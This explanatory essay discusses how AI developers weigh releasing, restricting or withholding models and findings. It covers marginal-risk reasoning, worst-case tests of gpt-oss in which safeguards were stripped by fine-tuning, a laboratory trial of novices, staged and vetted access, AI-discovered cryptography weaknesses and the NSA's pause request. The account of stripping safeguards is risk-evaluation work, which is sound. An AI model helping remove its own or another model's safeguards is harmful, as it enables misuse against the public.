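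The risk added by releasing an open-weight model depends on what criminals would use without it. Suppose criminals who write their own emails fool 30 employees in 1,000, those using a closed model fool 40, and those using an open-weight model fool 42. The last figure alone overstates the open model's danger, because criminals would fool at least 30 without it. Compared with the closed model, the open model adds 2 in 1,000. But if the closed model's developer blocks most such requests, the fairer comparison is with the criminals' own emails, and the open model adds 12.

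Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, scams, disinformation and biological weapons. Most studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, often because they covered only some of the steps needed to do so. Such poor evidence does not show that the risk was low. The 25 researchers who signed the paper included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with an interest in open models, although their test can just as easily count against a release. The paper dates from early 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

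The test has a weakness because each release changes what people can already do. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% compared with the one before. No single release looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by 63%. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns against this and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk in advance. Better defences can also keep total risk down, even as models improve.

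### Testing the worst case

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. Outsiders would be able to remove the model's safeguards, so testing only the original version would have missed much of the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, where misuse could do great harm.

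Even these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" capability level in the company's safety rules for both areas. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This test is much more relevant than asking a model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But Wallace and colleagues could try only the training methods they knew, while outsiders can keep improving gpt-oss for years. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI could monitor and block o3's users, so two equally capable models can pose different risks. OpenAI was also judging its own product, so the result would be more trustworthy if an independent group had repeated the work.

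Even an accurate test of a model's knowledge may not show how much the model would help an attacker. Leading models beat experts on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received help, and independent judges assessed the results, which left little room to favour a particular finding.

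The trial is good evidence that those models could not turn most beginners into competent biologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. If 10% of unaided novices succeed and each of the two groups has about 76 people, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the success rate to about 27%. The trial could easily miss a rise from 10% to 15%, which could still matter if many people tried.

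The trial also cannot show what later models can do, or how much any model would help a trained biologist. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known rather than novel weapons, according to its "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5". Only a new trial could show whether the newer models help people in the laboratory, but such trials take months, so their results may always describe models that companies have already replaced.

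### Options between release and secrecy

Developers can share a model while limiting access to it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* treats such alternatives as ways to get some of the benefits of open source at less risk. With staged release, a developer can learn from a small or closely monitored version before publishing the full one. This works only if the later versions stay private until their release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

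Weights shared only with approved researchers can still leak and be misused. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread despite the company's restrictions. If a company gives weights to 500 people and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. Companies can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on their own computers and vetting the people who use the model there.

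In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 ("Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI also limited access in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

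Vetted access gives defenders a head start, but the company decides who counts as a defender. It may approve a hospital's security team but turn away an unknown student with a good idea. Users may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company if it can end their access.

Delayed disclosure applies the same idea to a discovery. In the earlier example, suppose a researcher privately warns the software's maker, whose fix halves the harm. Attackers still have only an 80% chance of finding the flaw, so the expected harm falls from 80 to 40. If the researcher had published immediately and the fix had worked equally well, the expected harm would have been 50. The delay therefore reduces the expected harm by 10, as long as the maker uses the time to write the fix and get it to users.

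### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography provides the mathematical methods that keep messages and payments secure, and in 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in them. Anthropic disclosed less as the practical danger increased:

| Findings | Danger to systems in use | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and a simplified form of AES, July | None at the time | A description of both attacks |
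| Structured lattices, November | Far too costly to threaten them | The results, two weeks after showing outside experts |
| Weaknesses reported to the government, December | Real, but not immediate | That they exist, but not the methods |

HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, and AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that neither attack affected any system in production. The November results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed these results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that included some of those cryptographers, found that the new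 attack required vastly more computing resources than existing ones, which were already impractical.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

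Rediscovery seems likely, since two companies found weaknesses independently. Organisations can fix the problem by switching to the post-quantum standards, but the switch will be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organisations may take much longer. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The NSA also said adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications. If they learn to break the old methods, they can read those stored messages even after everyone has switched.

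The two companies could warn people without explaining the attack, because nobody needs to understand the weakness to switch. This makes a strong case for withholding the methods for now, but without the code or the proof, outsiders have to take the companies' and the government's word for the claims. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Claims about a modest speedup are harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

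The US government went beyond delaying publication and asked the companies to pause the research itself. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did so, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei (2026) reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to demand a first look at significant findings.

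The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it. If American labs stop trying, adversaries can continue, and defenders may not learn which methods are weak. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many researchers without such a financial interest accept the same principle. CIRG also asked AI labs to share the attacks that failed, because a method that has survived serious attempts to break it deserves more trust.

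The best reason for a pause is that unpublished findings can still be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Once a lab has found an attack, it must guard the finding for years. But a pause protects the public only if others don't find the attack themselves. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead. Better security would reduce the risk of theft without giving up that time, although no lab can guarantee that its findings are safe.

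The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The proposed clearances could also stop some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, and eventually failed.

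### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A company that wants to protect its lead can say that it is protecting the public, and outsiders usually can't see its internal discussions. But they can check whether a restriction fits the danger. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, which would have interested its competitors but hardly helped a scammer. DeepMind gave AlphaFold 3's weights to approved academics but not to drug companies. Drug companies are not obviously more likely than universities to misuse the model, but they compete with DeepMind's spin-off, Isomorphic Labs.

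A company's safety reason for a restriction is more believable when the restriction goes against the company's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI can't sell an attack on the internet's encryption, and publishing one would have impressed mathematicians and possible recruits. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for their silence, although government pressure may explain part of it. Limiting a model's cybersecurity abilities also turns away some paying customers.

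Caution can also be good for business. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Restricting a model can help reassure governments, and announcing that it is too dangerous for general release also advertises how powerful it is.

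Commercial and safety motives often lead to the same decision. When Meta published Muse Spark Open only after it had better closed models, it protected its lead and avoided releasing its most capable system. A six-month delay gives a company time to launch a product and defenders time to prepare, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the delay alone.

Some safety arguments could also be used to justify withholding almost anything a lab might want to keep secret. A method that halves the cost of training gives little direct help to a scammer, but it could help a careless lab catch up with a careful one, which was Bostrom's main worry. The same reasoning applies to every useful discovery about AI, so a lab can't use it to decide which papers to withhold. A company that relies on it should at least say which competitors it fears, what they would do with the method, and when it would be safe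 to publish.

Someone other than the developer could judge such claims. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that critics needn't fear losing access. According to VandeHei, the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may have its own reasons to hide a weakness. Because its reviews are secret, researchers can't tell which models were stopped or whether the danger justified it.
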